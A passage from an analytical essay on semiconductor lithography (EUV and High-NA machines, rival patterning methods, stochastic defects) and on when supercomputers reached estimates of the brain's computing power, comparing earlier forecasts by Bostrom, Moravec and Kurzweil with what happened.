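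No company sells a processor made from molecular switches. Carbon nanotubes, Kurzweil's preferred material, are a little further along. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, but they used ordinary photolithography to make it, and it was far less capable than a commercial chip. Computers kept improving after 2010, as Joy came to expect, but through photolithography, which he had expected to reach its end. Reed's caution about the alternatives was more accurate.

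### How an EUV machine works

No lamp or ordinary laser produces strong light at 13.5 nm, so the machine makes it from hot tin:

1. A nozzle releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second into a vacuum chamber. Each is roughly 25 µm across.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse then turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose about ten electrons each. These atoms give off light at around 13.5 nm.
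3. A curved mirror collects the light and directs it into the rest of the machine, while a flow of hydrogen keeps tin from settling on the mirror.
4. More mirrors spread the light over a reflective mask. A final set shrinks the mask's image fourfold and projects it onto the resist.

The mirrors consist of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. A single boundary between layers reflects very little EUV light, so each pair of layers is made about 7 nm thick, half the light's wavelength, which makes the reflections from all the boundaries reinforce each other. The mask is the same kind of mirror with a light-absorbing pattern on top.

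### Why EUV took two decades

Japanese researchers printed the first patterns with projected EUV light in the mid-1980s. The consortium that Moore had mentioned began work in 1997, and ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006. In 2018 TSMC was still making its first "7 nm" chips without EUV. In 2019 a second version of the process used EUV on a few layers, and Samsung introduced EUV at about the same time.

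Most of the delay came from the light source. In 2008, SPIE wrote that the big question was whether EUV machines could produce enough light to process at least 100 wafers an hour. In the early 2010s, sources gave only about 10 watts, and less than 2 percent of the light survives the mirrors, so at most 0.2 watts reached the wafer. A typical resist needed about 20 millijoules per square centimetre, or 14 joules for a 300 mm wafer. By a rough calculation, the exposure alone would take at least 70 seconds, which limits the machine to about 50 wafers an hour even if it loses no other light and no time between exposures. ASML demonstrated a 250-watt source in 2017, and its machines then reached about 125 wafers an hour.

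Masks were also hard to make, because a flaw a few nanometres high under the mirror layers can spoil the image. The work was so expensive that ASML asked its customers for help, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in the company and paid for some of its research.

Even when EUV machines worked, they saved money only on some layers of a chip. Around 2018 an EUV machine cost more than $120 million, roughly twice as much as an immersion machine, and processed fewer than half as many wafers an hour. The machine cost per exposure was therefore more than four times as high. EUV was cheaper where one exposure replaced three or four immersion exposures and the etching and coating between them, and more expensive elsewhere.

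The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to Chinese chipmakers since 2019. *中은 EUV도 막혔는데* (박 and 황, 2026) reports that these chipmakers still make advanced chips by exposing layers repeatedly with immersion machines. This takes longer and costs more, and a larger share of the chips fail. So EUV was not strictly necessary for printing a 7 nm chip, although it made such chips cheaper.

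Immersion machines also remain essential to companies that own EUV machines. ASML plans to raise its capacity for both kinds by 30 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, about 70 percent in total. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, does not think that will be enough to meet demand, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026).

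### High-NA EUV at the end of 2026

High-NA EUV is the version with an NA of 0.55. In April 2024, Intel assembled the first commercial machine, which weighs 165 tons, at its development factory in Oregon. The second model processes 175 wafers an hour with an alignment accuracy of 0.7 nm, according to The Next Web's *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*.

Intel is the only company that uses High-NA EUV for chips on sale. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using it to print some layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors. These chips are made with the 18A process, and ordinary EUV machines can print the same layers with equal yields (shares of working chips), so Panther Lake doesn't need High-NA, as The Next Web points out. Intel gets extra output from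 machines it already owns, and practice for later processes.

Intel's count of more than a million High-NA EUV wafers includes machine tests and research as well as production. ASML's total for all its customers is 1.35 million wafers, from ten machines at four companies, according to TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*. Neither company has said how many of those wafers became products.

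Other chipmakers have waited mainly because of the cost. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) puts the price at $380 million per machine. The machine also exposes only half as much area at a time as older ones. Its wider mirrors would make light strike the mask at a greater slant, and the raised pattern on the mask would cast shadows. The designers avoided this by making the optics shrink the image eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so a mask of the usual size covers a field of only 26 by 16.5 mm. The largest AI chips fill the whole field of an older machine, so chipmakers would have to print them as two halves that join exactly.

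One High-NA exposure can replace several ordinary ones. Cnews.cz's *Intel vylepšil svůj 1,8nm proces* mentions cases in which production steps fall from 40 to 10. Whether the saving outweighs High-NA's price depends on the layer and the size of the chip. In November 2026, *Intel начала устанавливать оборудование на новом заводе в Аризоне* still described the economic gain as unclear.

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, said in the summer of 2026 that High-NA was too expensive to introduce soon (Lapedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). In September it committed to using the machines in volume from 2030. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) calls this a major shift after years of playing the technology down. TSMC still schedules its A14 and A13 processes before then, for 2028 and 2029, according to *TSMC подготовила 1,4-нм техпроцесс A14 к проектированию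 чипов* (2026).

Memory makers plan to adopt High-NA sooner. ASML (2026) says Samsung will use it for memory chips by 2028, and SK hynix has the same target. A memory chip is much smaller than a large AI processor, so High-NA's smaller exposure field matters less. Samsung also plans to wait until 2030 to use High-NA for its logic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*.

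ASML and TSMC want to solve the problem of the half-sized field by using masks 12 inches across instead of 6. The target dates are 2031 for a pilot line and 2033 for production (ASML, 2026). ASML expects the change to raise a machine's output by up to 40 percent, but suppliers of masks, inspection machines and design software would have to adapt.

### Current attempts at something else

Several companies claim to have a better light source or a way to make chips without ASML's machines, but most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

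The American start-up Substrate is reviving x-ray lithography with a particle accelerator. It raised $100 million in 2025 and wants to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by 2030. Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* reports the company's claims of printing contacts 12 nm wide and irregularly placed holes with their centres 30 nm apart. Irregular holes are harder to print than regular lines, so this would be a strong result. But the spacing is close to the 32 nm pitch of the wires that Intel already makes with EUV, and a few good images are little evidence of the process's speed, defect rate or alignment.

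Outsiders disagree about how much Substrate has achieved. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* judged that the company had at least partly overcome the two old obstacles, optics and a bright source. Particle News' *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise* notes that Reuters could not verify the images. Hutcheson (2025) stressed in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* that the company had no product for sale, and Fox Chapel Research questioned both the technology and the founders' record in a report.

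xLight, another American start-up, has a less radical plan. It wants to replace the tin plasma with a free-electron laser, in which fast electrons give off light as magnets bend their path back and forth. One large laser outside the factory would supply EUV light to several of ASML's machines. The US government finalised a $150 million award in June 2026, as NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) reports, and the company aims to use a prototype in Albany, New York, in 2028. The award pays for building the prototype, so nobody yet knows whether it will deliver the promised power reliably. If it works, chipmakers will still print with masks and mirrors.

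Inversion Semiconductor also wants to make light with fast electrons, accelerated by a powerful laser in a plasma. It claims this could make chip production 15 times faster and would give 500 million pulses of light per second, 10,000 times as many as ASML's source. The number of pulses means little without the energy of each one. According to 快科技's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026), the company has raised about half a million dollars from investors, shares a $750,000 government award with a national laboratory, and admits that it is years away from a test machine. In China, engineers are building a synchrotron with a ring 480 metres around, and one of its beamlines will serve EUV research. The synchrotron will not print chips, according to Chip.pl's *Chiny pokazały absurd współczesnej elektroniki. 192 metry, żeby walczyć o nanometry* (2026).

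Stamping, or nanoimprint lithography, is the closest to use of the older rivals. The Japanese company Canon bought the leading nanoimprint firm in 2014 and in 2023 began selling a machine for advanced chips that it says can print lines 14 nm wide. Memory makers have tested the method, partly because memory chips have spare cells that can replace defective ones. No manufacturer has announced that it makes leading processors this way.

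A single electron beam still needs one to two weeks to expose a wafer. A Russian group says many beams in parallel could do it in five to seven minutes, but it has built only the array of electron sources. TechRadar's *Russian startup claims it could produce silicon wafers in five minutes* puts a working prototype about three years away. At seven minutes per wafer, the machine would expose about nine wafers an hour, a twentieth of the speed of a High-NA machine.

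Atom-by-atom patterning works in the laboratory. The Texas company Zyvex Labs uses the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and other atoms can then attach where the silicon is bare. The method suits experimental devices that need only a few precisely placed atoms. In *Digital atomic scale fabrication an inverse Moore's Law*, researchers at Zyvex and two universities argue that such methods will eventually replace Moore's law with a new exponential trend. They expect the trend to start slowly in a few niche markets.

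### Was EUV a new process?

Chipmakers needed a new process by about 2019 if that includes projecting the same kind of image with shorter-wavelength light (EUV), although they could have continued without it for a while at a higher cost. They have not needed molecular construction or a way to print wafers without projected light, although they use electron beams to make the masks.

Multiple patterning complicates the second answer. When a chipmaker uses spacers, the thickness of a deposited film sets the width of the finest lines, and light prints only the coarser pattern that guides them. Someone who said in 1998 that projected light alone would never print a 20 nm half-pitch was right about 193 nm light. But chipmakers didn't have to wait for an invention. They added the extra steps one layer at a time, using the same coating and etching machines as before.

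Bostrom counted the move to EUV as leaving the optical range, with good reason. Some people in Hogan's article considered EUV closer to x-rays than to optics, and Yen called it "more of a revolution". EUV machines can't use lenses or the old light sources, and the light can't travel through air. The resist also works differently. An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts, 14 times as much as a photon of 193 nm light, and knocks electrons out of the resist. These electrons then cause most of the chemical changes.

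EUV can also be seen as a continuation of earlier photolithography. An EUV machine still projects a reduced image of a mask onto a coated wafer, prints a whole field in one sweep, and has its resolution set by λ/NA. A factory can also use EUV for a few layers and immersion for the rest. This view is more useful for the ceiling argument, because the predicted stall depended on the end of printing with light.

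Donald's milder prediction of a hesitation did come true for one company, Intel. It planned its 10 nm process for about 2016 and tried to print wires with a half-pitch of 18 nm without EUV, but the chips did not arrive in volume until 2019. Intel blamed much of the delay on the number of patterning steps. TSMC chose a slightly coarser pitch and started making its comparable 7 nm chips in 2018.

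## When did computers reach the brain estimates, and what got them there?

Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations per second, the low estimate of the brain's computing power, in 2005. They passed the high estimate, 10^17, in 2016 or 2018, depending on how one measures their speed. Chipmakers printed the processors in these machines using lenses and ultraviolet light with longer wavelengths than extreme ultraviolet (EUV).

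TOP500 (2026) ranks the fastest known supercomputers every June and November. It measures speed with Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. Manufacturers also quote a peak speed, which a machine would reach only if its processors never had to wait for data. The table gives the first machine on the list to pass each mark, along with the manufacturing process and light used to make the processors that do most of its arithmetic.

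| Mark, in ops | Machine | Year | Linpack speed | Process | Light for the finest layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L | 2005 | 2.6 × 10^14 by October | 130 nm | 248 nm, very probably |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 65 nm | 193 nm |
| 10^16 | K computer | 2011 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 45 nm | 193 nm |
| 10^17, by peak speed | Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | 9.3 × 10^16 | 28 nm, by press accounts | 193 nm with water |
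| 10^17, on Linpack | Summit | 2018 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 12 nm | 193 nm with water, double patterning |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | Fugaku | 2020 | 4.2 × 10^17 | 7 nm | 193 nm with water, multiple patterning |
| 10^18 | Frontier | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 6 nm | EUV on some layers |

### The low estimate, at 130 nm

In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain. *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture* (Gara, Blumrich et al.) gives the process for its chips as 130 nm, the size Bostrom had hoped phase-shift masks would reach with ordinary ultraviolet light. Such processes were well established by then. *A 0.13µm CMOS Platform with Cu/Low-k Interconnects for System On Chip Applications* (Schiml, Biesemans et al.) had described one that IBM shared with two other chipmakers. Leading manufacturers printed the finest layers of this generation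 with 248 nm light, so IBM very probably did too.

ASCI Red, the fastest machine of 1997, would have reached only about 2.9 × 10^13 ops if its chips had been shrunk to 0.13 µm. Blue Gene/L was nine times faster than that, mostly because it had 65,536 processor chips, seven times as many as ASCI Red.

These chips were deliberately slow. Gara and colleagues found that low-power processors running at a moderate clock rate did 2 to 10 times as much computing per watt as the fastest ones. A rack of 1,024 chips drew 27.5 kilowatts, so the 64 racks of the full machine drew about 1.8 megawatts. The designers estimated that conventional high-performance processors would have needed more than 10 megawatts for the same peak speed.

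Many slow processors are useful only if a program can keep them all busy. If a thousandth of the work has to run on one processor, the program can never run more than 1,000 times faster than on one processor, however many share the rest. Gara and colleagues reported that programs for large machines already had almost no such work left. The usual problems were uneven loads and operations that involve every processor, such as adding up one number from each. Blue Gene/L therefore had a separate network for those operations and another that let processors wait for one another. When Moravec tried a parallel machine in 1992, its processors spent most of their time exchanging data, a problem that faster networks later helped solve.

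### The high estimate, still without EUV

The Chinese machine Sunway TaihuLight passed 10^17 in peak speed in 2016, but not on the Linpack benchmark. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helped found the supercomputer ranking, gives its peak as 1.25 × 10^17 and its Linpack speed as 9.3 × 10^16 in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10^17 on Linpack in 2018. TaihuLight's chips were made without EUV, whatever their exact process, because no chipmaker sold chips printed with EUV before about 2019.

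Bostrom's unrounded estimate for the brain was 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which Japan's Fugaku supercomputer passed in 2020. Fugaku's chips were made with TSMC's first 7 nm process, which still used 193 nm light. Frontier was the first top-ranked supercomputer with chips made using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In 2022 it passed 10^18 operations per second, ten times the rounded high estimate of 10^17.

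China may have reached 10^18 earlier and with older technology. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, gives the OceanLight supercomputer's Linpack speed as 1.22 × 10^18 and reports a rumour that it was running in March 2021. It used 14 nm-generation chips. A second Chinese machine, Tianhe-3, reached about 1.3 × 10^18 later that year. China submitted neither machine to the list, so the evidence comes from scientific papers and what Chinese researchers told colleagues abroad. Morgan describes the machines as hot, large and presumably expensive.

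The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, is also Chinese. It entered the list in June 2026 at 2.198 × 10^18 ops and still ranked first in November (TOP500, 2026). Its builders have not said who made its processors or on what process. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* names a 7 nm-class process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC as the obvious candidate, because the project cannot use EUV machines or TSMC's factories. Nobody has confirmed this by examining a chip.

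If the guess is right, a computer made without EUV is now 22 times faster than the high estimate for the brain. LineShine is 22 percent faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, but draws 42 percent more power, about 42 megawatts. TSMC made El Capitan's main processors with EUV, but the two machines' designs differ so much that EUV can't account for all of El Capitan's better efficiency.

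### How the forecasts did

| Forecaster | Target | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Supercomputer of 10^14 ops | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom | Supercomputer of 10^17 ops | 2015 to 2024 | 2016 by peak speed, 2018 on Linpack |
| Moravec | Supercomputer more powerful than a brain, at 10^14 | About 2008 | 2005 |
| Yudkowsky | 10^17 ops | About 2021 | 2018 |
| Moravec | Brain-equivalent machine for about $1,000 | 2020s | Enough arithmetic by 2025, far too little memory |
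| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 ops for $1,000 | 2023 to 2024 | Not yet |

Bostrom's dates hold up well. Supercomputers reached even his unrounded figure in 2020, within the range he allowed. But he was calculating when supercomputers would reach a certain speed, so the dates are no evidence that his estimate of the brain's computing power was correct.

He had assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. The record doubled about every 12.5 months from ASCI Red to Blue Gene/L, about every 17 months from Blue Gene/L to Summit, and about every 23 months from Summit to LineShine. If it had doubled every 23 months from the beginning, supercomputers would not reach 10^17 until about 2028. His forecast for the high estimate succeeded partly because so much of the growth came early.

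Bostrom had expected IBM's Blue Gene to reach 10^15 operations per second around 2005, but Blue Gene/L's peak was about a third of that, and the first machine to pass 10^15 came three years later.

The November 2026 list contained only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. This suggests that public supercomputing has slowed, but it is much weaker evidence about computing as a whole, because the companies with the largest AI data centres rarely submit their machines. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, thinks LineShine would not make the top five if those companies took part (The Express Tribune, 2026).

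Bostrom also expected AI researchers to wait up to ten years for machines as powerful as the best supercomputers. That was about right for the low estimate. In 2016 Nvidia began selling a $129,000 computer with a peak speed of 1.7 × 10^14 ops on 16-bit numbers. There was hardly any wait for the high estimate. In May 2018, a month before Summit appeared on the list, Google announced that a full cluster of its newest AI chips would exceed 10^17 ops, though it was counting operations on much shorter numbers than Linpack uses.

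### From ASCI Red to El Capitan

Comparing ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, with El Capitan can help show how much of this growth came from finer printing. El Capitan is a better end point than LineShine because its processors and price are public. The power and cost figures for ASCI Red are approximate.

| | ASCI Red, late 1997 | El Capitan, 2026 | Growth |
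|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack speed | 1.34 × 10^12 | 1.81 × 10^18 | × 1.35 million |
| Processors | about 9,150 | about 45,000 | × 4.9 |
| Speed per processor | 1.5 × 10^8 | 4.0 × 10^13 | × 275,000 |
| Power | about 0.85 MW | about 30 MW | × 35 |
| Price | about $50 million | about $600 million | × 12, or × 6 after inflation |

Nearly all the growth is in the speed of each processor, but the meaning of "processor" has changed. ASCI Red used the Pentium Pro, a package containing a processor chip and a separate memory chip, with about 21 million transistors on roughly 400 mm² of silicon in total. El Capitan's processor, the AMD MI300A, joins and stacks more than a dozen chips in one package. It has 146 billion transistors on roughly 2,400 mm² of silicon, according to outside measurements of the chips.

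With these figures, we can split the 1.35-million-fold increase into five factors. The increase equals about 20.4 doublings, and the last column shows how many each factor contributed.

| Source of growth | Factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More processors | × 4.9 | 11% |
| More silicon in each processor | × 6 | 13% |
| More transistors per mm² | × 1,150 | 50% |
| Higher clock rate, from 0.2 to about 2.1 GHz | × 10.5 | 17% |
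| More arithmetic per transistor in each clock cycle | × 3.8 | 9% |

Higher transistor density accounts for half the doublings, and more silicon for about a quarter. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so finer features explain much of the increase in clock rate, which brings their total share to somewhere between a half and two thirds. Some of the density came from better layouts rather than finer lines, which lowers that share.

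Higher spending accounts for only part of the growth. After inflation, El Capitan cost about six times as much as ASCI Red but contained about 30 times as much silicon. So the price of computing fell mainly because the same amount of silicon could do more computing, though buying silicon in bulk and cheaper assembly also helped.

If chipmakers had never printed features finer than 0.35 µm, but engineers had still used 30 times as much silicon and made the same improvement in design, ASCI Red's successor would have reached about 1.5 × 10^14 ops, just above the low estimate. At ASCI Red's power per square millimetre, it would have drawn about 25 megawatts, somewhat less than El Capitan. This calculation may overstate what the old technology could do, since some of the better designs may be practical only with billions of transistors. Even so, a halt in printing improvements would have done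 little to stop a determined builder from reaching the low estimate.

If chip printing had stopped at 130 nm, reaching the high estimate of 10^17 operations per second would take about 385 copies of Blue Gene/L, with 25 million processor chips and a power draw of nearly 700 megawatts. That is physically possible but well beyond any supercomputer budget so far. Finer printing with 193 nm light made a machine of that speed feasible for a single laboratory.

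### One machine, five speeds

All these dates treat one 64-bit operation as one brain operation, which is a convention rather than a finding. LineShine shows how much the dates depend on that convention. The table combines the official test results with figures from Dongarra.

| What one counts | LineShine's speed, in ops |
|---|---|
| HPCG, a test with heavy data traffic | 2.2 × 10^16 |
| A simulation of a whole brain, on about 80% of the machine | 2.4 × 10^16 |
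| Linpack, 64-bit numbers | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| HPL-MxP, mostly shorter numbers | 7.9 × 10^18 |
| Peak speed on 8-bit whole numbers | 4.0 × 10^19 |

The highest figure is about 1,800 times the lowest. That is wider than the gap between Bostrom's low and high estimates for the brain.

Part of the spread comes from how many bits each number uses. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and take less time to fetch. The HPL-MxP test uses short numbers to solve the equations roughly, then refines the answer to full accuracy. El Capitan is 9.2 times as fast on this test as on Linpack, while LineShine is only 3.6 times as fast and drops to fourth place. The ranking therefore depends on the precision the work requires. If about 8 bits are enough for a synapse, as Carlsmith guessed, Linpack understates how much useful arithmetic these machines can do.

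Moving data has a larger effect, and in the opposite direction. Each LineShine processor can perform 60 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but its fastest memory can deliver only about half a trillion 64-bit numbers in that time. To stay busy, the processor has to use every number it fetches about 120 times. Linpack allows this because it uses the same numbers in many multiplications. In HPCG most coefficients in the equations are zero, so the processor does little with each number it fetches. LineShine has the highest HPCG speed in the world, but that is only 1 percent of its Linpack speed. On HPCG, no listed supercomputer has reached 10^17 ops, and the best has only just passed Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16.

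Simulating a brain seems to resemble HPCG more than Linpack, since a signal crossing a synapse uses that synapse's strength only once. The brain simulation in the table supports this. The program CerebroSim ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. It achieved 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1 percent of those nodes' peak.

The simulation also showed that a brain-like program can be split efficiently across many processors, which had long been in doubt. The program kept 91 percent of its efficiency when the researchers enlarged the network along with the number of nodes, and 94 percent when they added nodes but kept the network the same size. It did so even though each processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. Dongarra does not say how long the machine took to simulate one second of brain activity, so the result cannot settle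 whether 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s is enough for real time. The network also did not have to perform any task that a person can do.

### A brain for $1,000

Moravec's stricter target was a machine that could perform 10^14 operations per second, had 100 terabytes of memory, and sold for about $1,000 in the 2020s. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so his $1,000 is about $2,000 today.

Nvidia launched a graphics card for home computers, the GeForce RTX 5090, at $1,999 in January 2025. Shops have often charged a good deal more, and the card needs a computer around it. Its peak speeds are:

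- about 1.6 × 10^12 ops on 64-bit numbers, roughly ASCI Red's speed
- about 1.05 × 10^14 ops on 32-bit numbers
- about 8.4 × 10^14 ops on 8-bit whole numbers

The card matches Moravec's figure almost exactly on 32-bit numbers and exceeds it on shorter ones. The computer instructions in his 1998 estimate were mostly simple steps on numbers of 32 bits or fewer, so 32 bits seems a fair choice for the comparison. The card falls short of the 2 × 10^16 in Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of about 190 on 32-bit numbers and about 12 on 4-bit numbers, the shortest it handles.

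The card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less than Moravec's estimate of 100 terabytes. Even if a synapse holds only a quarter of a bit, the lowest estimate Carlsmith cites, the card has about 100 times too little memory. At $2 per gigabyte, close to the lowest price ordinary memory chips have reached, 100 terabytes would cost $200,000.

Moravec measured this balance by dividing a computer's memory by its speed, which gives roughly the time it takes to run through its memory once. One megabyte per MIPS gives one second, which he considered typical of both computers and nervous systems. He wrote that machines with much less memory for their speed seem fast but can run only small programs. The RTX 5090 takes about a third of a millisecond.

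Supercomputers also moved away from his ratio. Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 ops in the first half of 2005, with only half of its racks installed. Those racks held about 17 terabytes of memory, so the first machine to reach his speed target had only about a sixth of the memory he thought a brain needed. LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes, 130 times his figure, but that still comes to only about 6 milliseconds at its Linpack speed. For a cheap machine, the bottleneck has turned out to be memory, not speed as Bostrom had expected.

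Adding memory would not be enough, because the card would read it too slowly. The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 terabytes per second, so one pass through 100 terabytes would take almost a minute. If a brain has 10^14 synapses and each carries a signal every one to ten seconds, a computer simulating it with one byte per synapse has to fetch 10 to 100 terabytes per second. The card is 6 to 56 times too slow for that, even if it fetches only the strengths of the synapses in use.

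By Moravec's estimates, a $1,000 machine now matches the brain in arithmetic but not in memory. His figure of 100 terabytes is an estimate of what the brain stores, and nobody has shown that intelligence needs all of it, so a machine might think as well as a person with much less memory.

### Thirty years of thinking

Another comparison sets the total number of operations a brain performs, instead of its speed, against the number companies use to train AI models. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 operations by the age of 30.

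| Brain's speed, in ops | Operations in 30 years | A training run that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^23 | OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10^23 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), about 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | xAI's Grok 4 (2025), about 5 × 10^26 |

OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3. The other two are estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the one for Grok 4 is among the largest published. Newer models may well have used more, but their makers seldom publish their figures.

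At its Linpack speed, LineShine would do 30 years of a brain's computation in about 13 hours on the low estimate and about 17 months on the high one. Moravec had doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person. AI companies now spend far more than that on a single training run because they can sell copies of the trained model to millions of customers.

This comparison is even looser than those based on speed. Training runs mostly use 16-bit or shorter numbers. Counting 30 years of a brain's operations leaves out the structure that evolution had already given it at birth. A large language model also trains on trillions of words, while a person probably hears and reads fewer than a billion by the age of 30.

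A computer can match the brain's number of operations without matching its abilities, and it can beat people at a single task with far fewer. Training GPT-3 took as many operations as a brain performs in three lifetimes, by the low estimate, yet the model got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right in OpenAI's own tests. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion with a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for a brain.

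## How much further can printed silicon chips go, in size and in energy?

An EUV exposure uses so few photons that random variation spoils the pattern before features reach the optical limit. For a single exposure, that limit is a half-pitch of about 10 nm with ordinary EUV machines and 6 nm with High-NA ones. The finest wires on Intel's 18A chips have a half-pitch of 16 nm.

### Too few photons

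An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so at the same dose the resist absorbs only a fourteenth as many photons (*Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, 2024). The number of photons that a patch of resist absorbs varies by chance. If the average is N, the typical variation is √N, so the relative variation is 1/√N, which grows as the patch gets smaller.

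Take a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre and a square of resist 5 nm on a side:

1. One photon carries 1.47 × 10^-17 joules, and the dose is 3 × 10^-16 joules per square nanometre, so about 20 photons land on each square nanometre and about 510 on the square.
2. Most of them pass straight through. With the absorption that Chen, in *3D Consideration of Stochastic EUV Resist Exposure Variations*, assumes for a chemically amplified resist, a layer 30 nm thick absorbs about 14 percent, or 71 photons.
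3. The square root of 71 is 8.4, so the absorbed dose typically varies by about 12 percent from one square to the next.

With 193 nm light and the same absorption, the square would absorb about 1,000 photons and the variation would be 3 percent. Doubling the EUV dose lowers the variation only from 12 percent to 8 percent and doubles the exposure time. For features half the size, the relevant square has a quarter of the area, so keeping the variation at 12 percent takes four times the dose. A better resist helps more. Chen assumes metal-oxide resists absorb four times as strongly, which would lower the variation in this example to about 7 percent.

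The resist also adds randomness to that of the photons. Electrons that photons knock loose in the resist travel a short distance before they react, which blurs the pattern, and the resist's active molecules are unevenly spread. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) describes the visible results as rough line edges and an occasional missing feature in a large array.

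An even shorter wavelength would worsen the photon shortage, since halving the wavelength halves the number of photons for the same energy. *The future of lithography* adds that the loose electrons already limit resolution in EUV, and that more energetic light might make this worse.

### How often features fail

In 2025, Imec, a Belgian research centre where chipmakers test new methods, measured failures in a layer of contact holes of the "3 nm" generation. The holes were about 22 nm wide and 40 nm apart. Chen reports in *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* that about one in a million went missing or merged with a neighbour. Holes fail to open if they get too little light and merge if they get too much, so even the best dose of light produces both failures, in equal numbers.

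A failure rate of one in a million is far too high for a chip. A square centimetre filled with such holes would have about 60 billion of them, and about 60,000 would be faulty. Companies sell working chips of this generation, so their factories must have a much lower failure rate than the test did, and real layouts also have fewer holes. The test had already used a mask correction that accounts for random variation. Latypov reports in *Siemens-imec collaboration reduces stochastic failures in EUV lithography by orders of magnitude* that this correction cut failures by a factor of 10 to 100 but made edges slightly less accurate. Siemens sells the correction software, but imec made the measurements.

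Chen tried to explain the failure rate with a simulation in which a spot of resist fails if the number of neighboring spots that received the wrong exposure reaches a threshold. The simulated rate matches the measured one if the threshold is two, but changes by orders of magnitude if it is one or three. The simulation is therefore a plausible explanation of these failures, but unreliable for predicting failures in other patterns.

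A yield model that imec published in 2024 and calibrated on real wafers gives much lower figures. Chen (2025) reports in *IMEC's Advanced Node Yield Model Now Addresses EUV Stochastics* that the model assumes 0.005 defects per square centimetre for each mask used with 193 nm light, and 0.057 for each EUV mask at the tightest pitch. The EUV figure rises steeply once the pitch drops below about 40 nm. The share of chips without a defect is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D the defect density. For a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres, one EUV layer at the tightest pitch would leave 63 percent of chips without a defect, compared with 96 percent for one layer printed with 193 nm light. Designers can save some of the defective chips by adding spare circuits. In this model, replacing multiple patterning with EUV slightly raises the yield at the 7 nm node and lowers it at 5 nm.

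Results from High-NA machines are more encouraging. Imec printed lines at a pitch of 16 nm in a single exposure in 2024, but factories will need a larger pitch to get good yields, according to imec's *High NA EUV lithography*. Imec (2025) found good electrical yield in test wires at a pitch of 20 nm, which suggests few random defects. Seven months later, imec had reached a yield of 100 percent with ruthenium wires at that pitch and had also made some at 18 nm, according to *Imec advances single-patterning capabilities of high-NA litho* (van Gerven, 2025). A processor has kilometres of wire, far more than a test structure, so a defect rate low enough to give a perfect test result could still ruin a large chip.

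Chris Mack, the lithography specialist who wrote *Fab Future*, is now at Fractilia, which sells tools for measuring this kind of variation. He told Joosting, in *Random patterning variations cut semiconductor yield, costing billions*, that customers print dense features of 12 nm in research but run into random failures when they move them to production. Mack has a commercial interest in the problem, but imec's statement about yield is consistent with his account. If factories can eventually reach a pitch of 18 to 20 nm in one exposure, lines will be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fine as those on 18A chips, or between one and two of the old 1.4-fold steps. Multiple patterning could go further, at a higher cost.

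### Mirrors wider than 0.55

ASML has discussed machines for the 2030s with an NA of about 0.75, which would lower the minimum half-pitch from 6.1 to 4.5 nm. The light and the resist could probably work at this scale, since Giannopoulos and colleagues printed 5 nm lines by interference. However, when they printed 7.8 nm lines over a larger area, the contrast decreased away from the centre.

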